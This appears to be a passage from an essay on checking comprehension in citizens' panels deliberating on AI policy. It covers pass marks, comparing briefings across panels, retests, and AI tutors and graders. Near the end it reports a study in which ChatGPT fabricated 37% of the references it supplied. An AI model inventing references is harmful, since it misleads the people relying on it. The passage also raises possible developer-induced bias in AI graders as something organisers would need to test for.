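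A pass mark will misclassify some panellists, because some will pass by luck and others will fail through slips. Publishing the votes by score band would show whether support falls steadily as understanding rises, but this works only for fairly large panels. In a citizens' jury of 15, two or three people might fail, and the others could probably guess who they were. Organisers would need to keep the ballot secret by linking votes to scores with random numbers and publishing only group totals.

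Organisers should publish the control group's scores alongside the panel's, and could invite legislators to take the same test anonymously. Legislators can vote on AI without showing that they know anything about it, so publishing panelists' scores may seem to hold them to a higher standard. This is partly justified because legislators get their authority from elections, and voters can remove them, whereas a panel's authority depends on its having been well informed. But that difference doesn't explain why a score of 70% should count against a panel if the ministers who reject its verdict would have scored 50%. If the public averages 35% and the panel 70%, people can see that the panel knows considerably more than most of those who will judge its verdict.

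Comprehension scores alone wouldn't answer Lafont's objection that outsiders have no reason to think panelists share their values. Publishing some of the panelists' explanations alongside the scores would at least show outsiders which reasons persuaded the majority.

Re-teaching, a group minimum and published scores would offset much of each other's weaknesses if used together. Re-teaching helps the individuals who need it, the minimum prevents a vote while most of the panel is confused, and the published scores let outsiders judge any remaining confusion.

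### Repeat panels and later tests

Panelists can pass any of these checks after a slanted briefing if the questions have the same slant. Repeat panels could reveal the problem. Suppose two teams write briefings independently, and organisers give each briefing to two separate panels of 100 people. If support for protections is 62% and 58% in the panels given the first briefing, but 41% and 45% in those given the second, the choice of briefing has probably affected the result.

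Two panels, one for each briefing, would be much harder to interpret. Even if both had the same briefing and the same underlying level of support, chance alone would put them at least ten points apart about one time in six. The real variation would be larger, because panelists influence one another. O'Flynn and Sood point out that the same people could reach a different result if organisers sorted them into different small groups.

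Organisers could also ask every panel questions from both briefings. If people who read the first briefing did badly on questions about an objection that appeared only in the second, the organisers would know what the first had left out. They would still miss any error made by both teams writing the briefings, so the teams should include people who disagree about the science.

Few governments would pay for four panels. A cheaper version would split one panel in half for the first day, give each half a different briefing, and ask for opinions that evening. The two halves could then exchange material and discuss it together before voting. With 50 people in each half, only a gap of about 20 points or more would be good evidence that the briefings had influenced opinions differently.

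O'Flynn and Sood suggest asking panelists for their opinions several times during an event. Their opinions should change less as they approach the views they would hold if fully informed. If many panelists are still changing their minds on the final morning, the vote may be premature. But opinions can also settle because everyone has heard the same one-sided account, so this method works best alongside a comparison of briefings.

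A later test would show whether understanding lasts. In a trial in Botswana, 80% of participants passed the enrolment quiz at the first attempt, but only 63% passed the next one, which some took six months later and others about two years later. The pass rate rose to 72% and then 76% on later quizzes. Nurses went over the material with participants after each quiz, which may have helped, but people who understood the trial may also have been more likely to stay in it.

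For a citizens' assembly, a retest is most useful shortly before the vote, while there is still time to reteach what people have forgotten. It should use new questions, because someone who crammed for the first test may remember little beyond its answers. A test six months after the vote could show whether panelists can still explain their decision to other people, but not what they knew when they voted.

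### Could AI tutors and graders help?

AI could make teach-back cheaper by talking to every panelist at once. The evidence comes mostly from medicine and from older models. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. In one randomised trial, patients who had help from AI understood the risks of a procedure better than patients whose physicians led the consent process. But the models often wrote at too high a reading level, and in one study, ChatGPT fabricated 37% of the references it supplied. Current models are much more capable, so organisers would need to run new tests.

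A panelist who is too embarrassed to tell a professor "I still don't get it" may be willing to type it to a conversational AI system. *RESPECT*, a paper on one such system for consent, suggests that these tools could help people who defer to authority or want to seem like model participants.

An AI tutor may not check understanding unless organisers instruct it to. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* found that chatbots explaining cancer surgery almost never asked whether the patient had understood. The one exception was a ChatGPT answer that offered help with understanding a pathology result.

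In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI that strengthens panelists' abilities from AI that replaces them. They approve of using AI to turn a dense briefing into podcasts or videos, or to sort panelists' questions for the experts. They object to AI that weighs competing views for people or decides on its own what they don't know. That objection would apply to a tutor that silently diagnosed each panelist's gaps. A tutor would be easier to defend if it asked questions such as "Why would that matter to a workspace theorist?" and let the panelist decide whether to seek help.

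Grading is a more promising use of AI. If 150 panelists each wrote four explanations, two human coders would each need about 30 hours to read all 600 answers at three minutes per answer. An AI model could mark them all quickly, leaving people to check a random sample and any borderline cases. AI could also draft questions. According to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote from consent forms agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time. The model made errors when it went beyond the source text, so an AI grader should work only from the briefing and an answer key that rival experts have approved.

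Organisers would also have to check the grader for bias, because developers train their models in what to say about AI consciousness. Organisers could write pairs of equally good explanations, one ending in support of protections for AI and the other against them, and see whether the marks differ. They could also compare the marks given by models from several companies with those given by human markers on opposing sides of the debate. If the panel is deciding whether AI companies need a licence, none of those companies' models should be the final judge of whether the panelists have understood the question.
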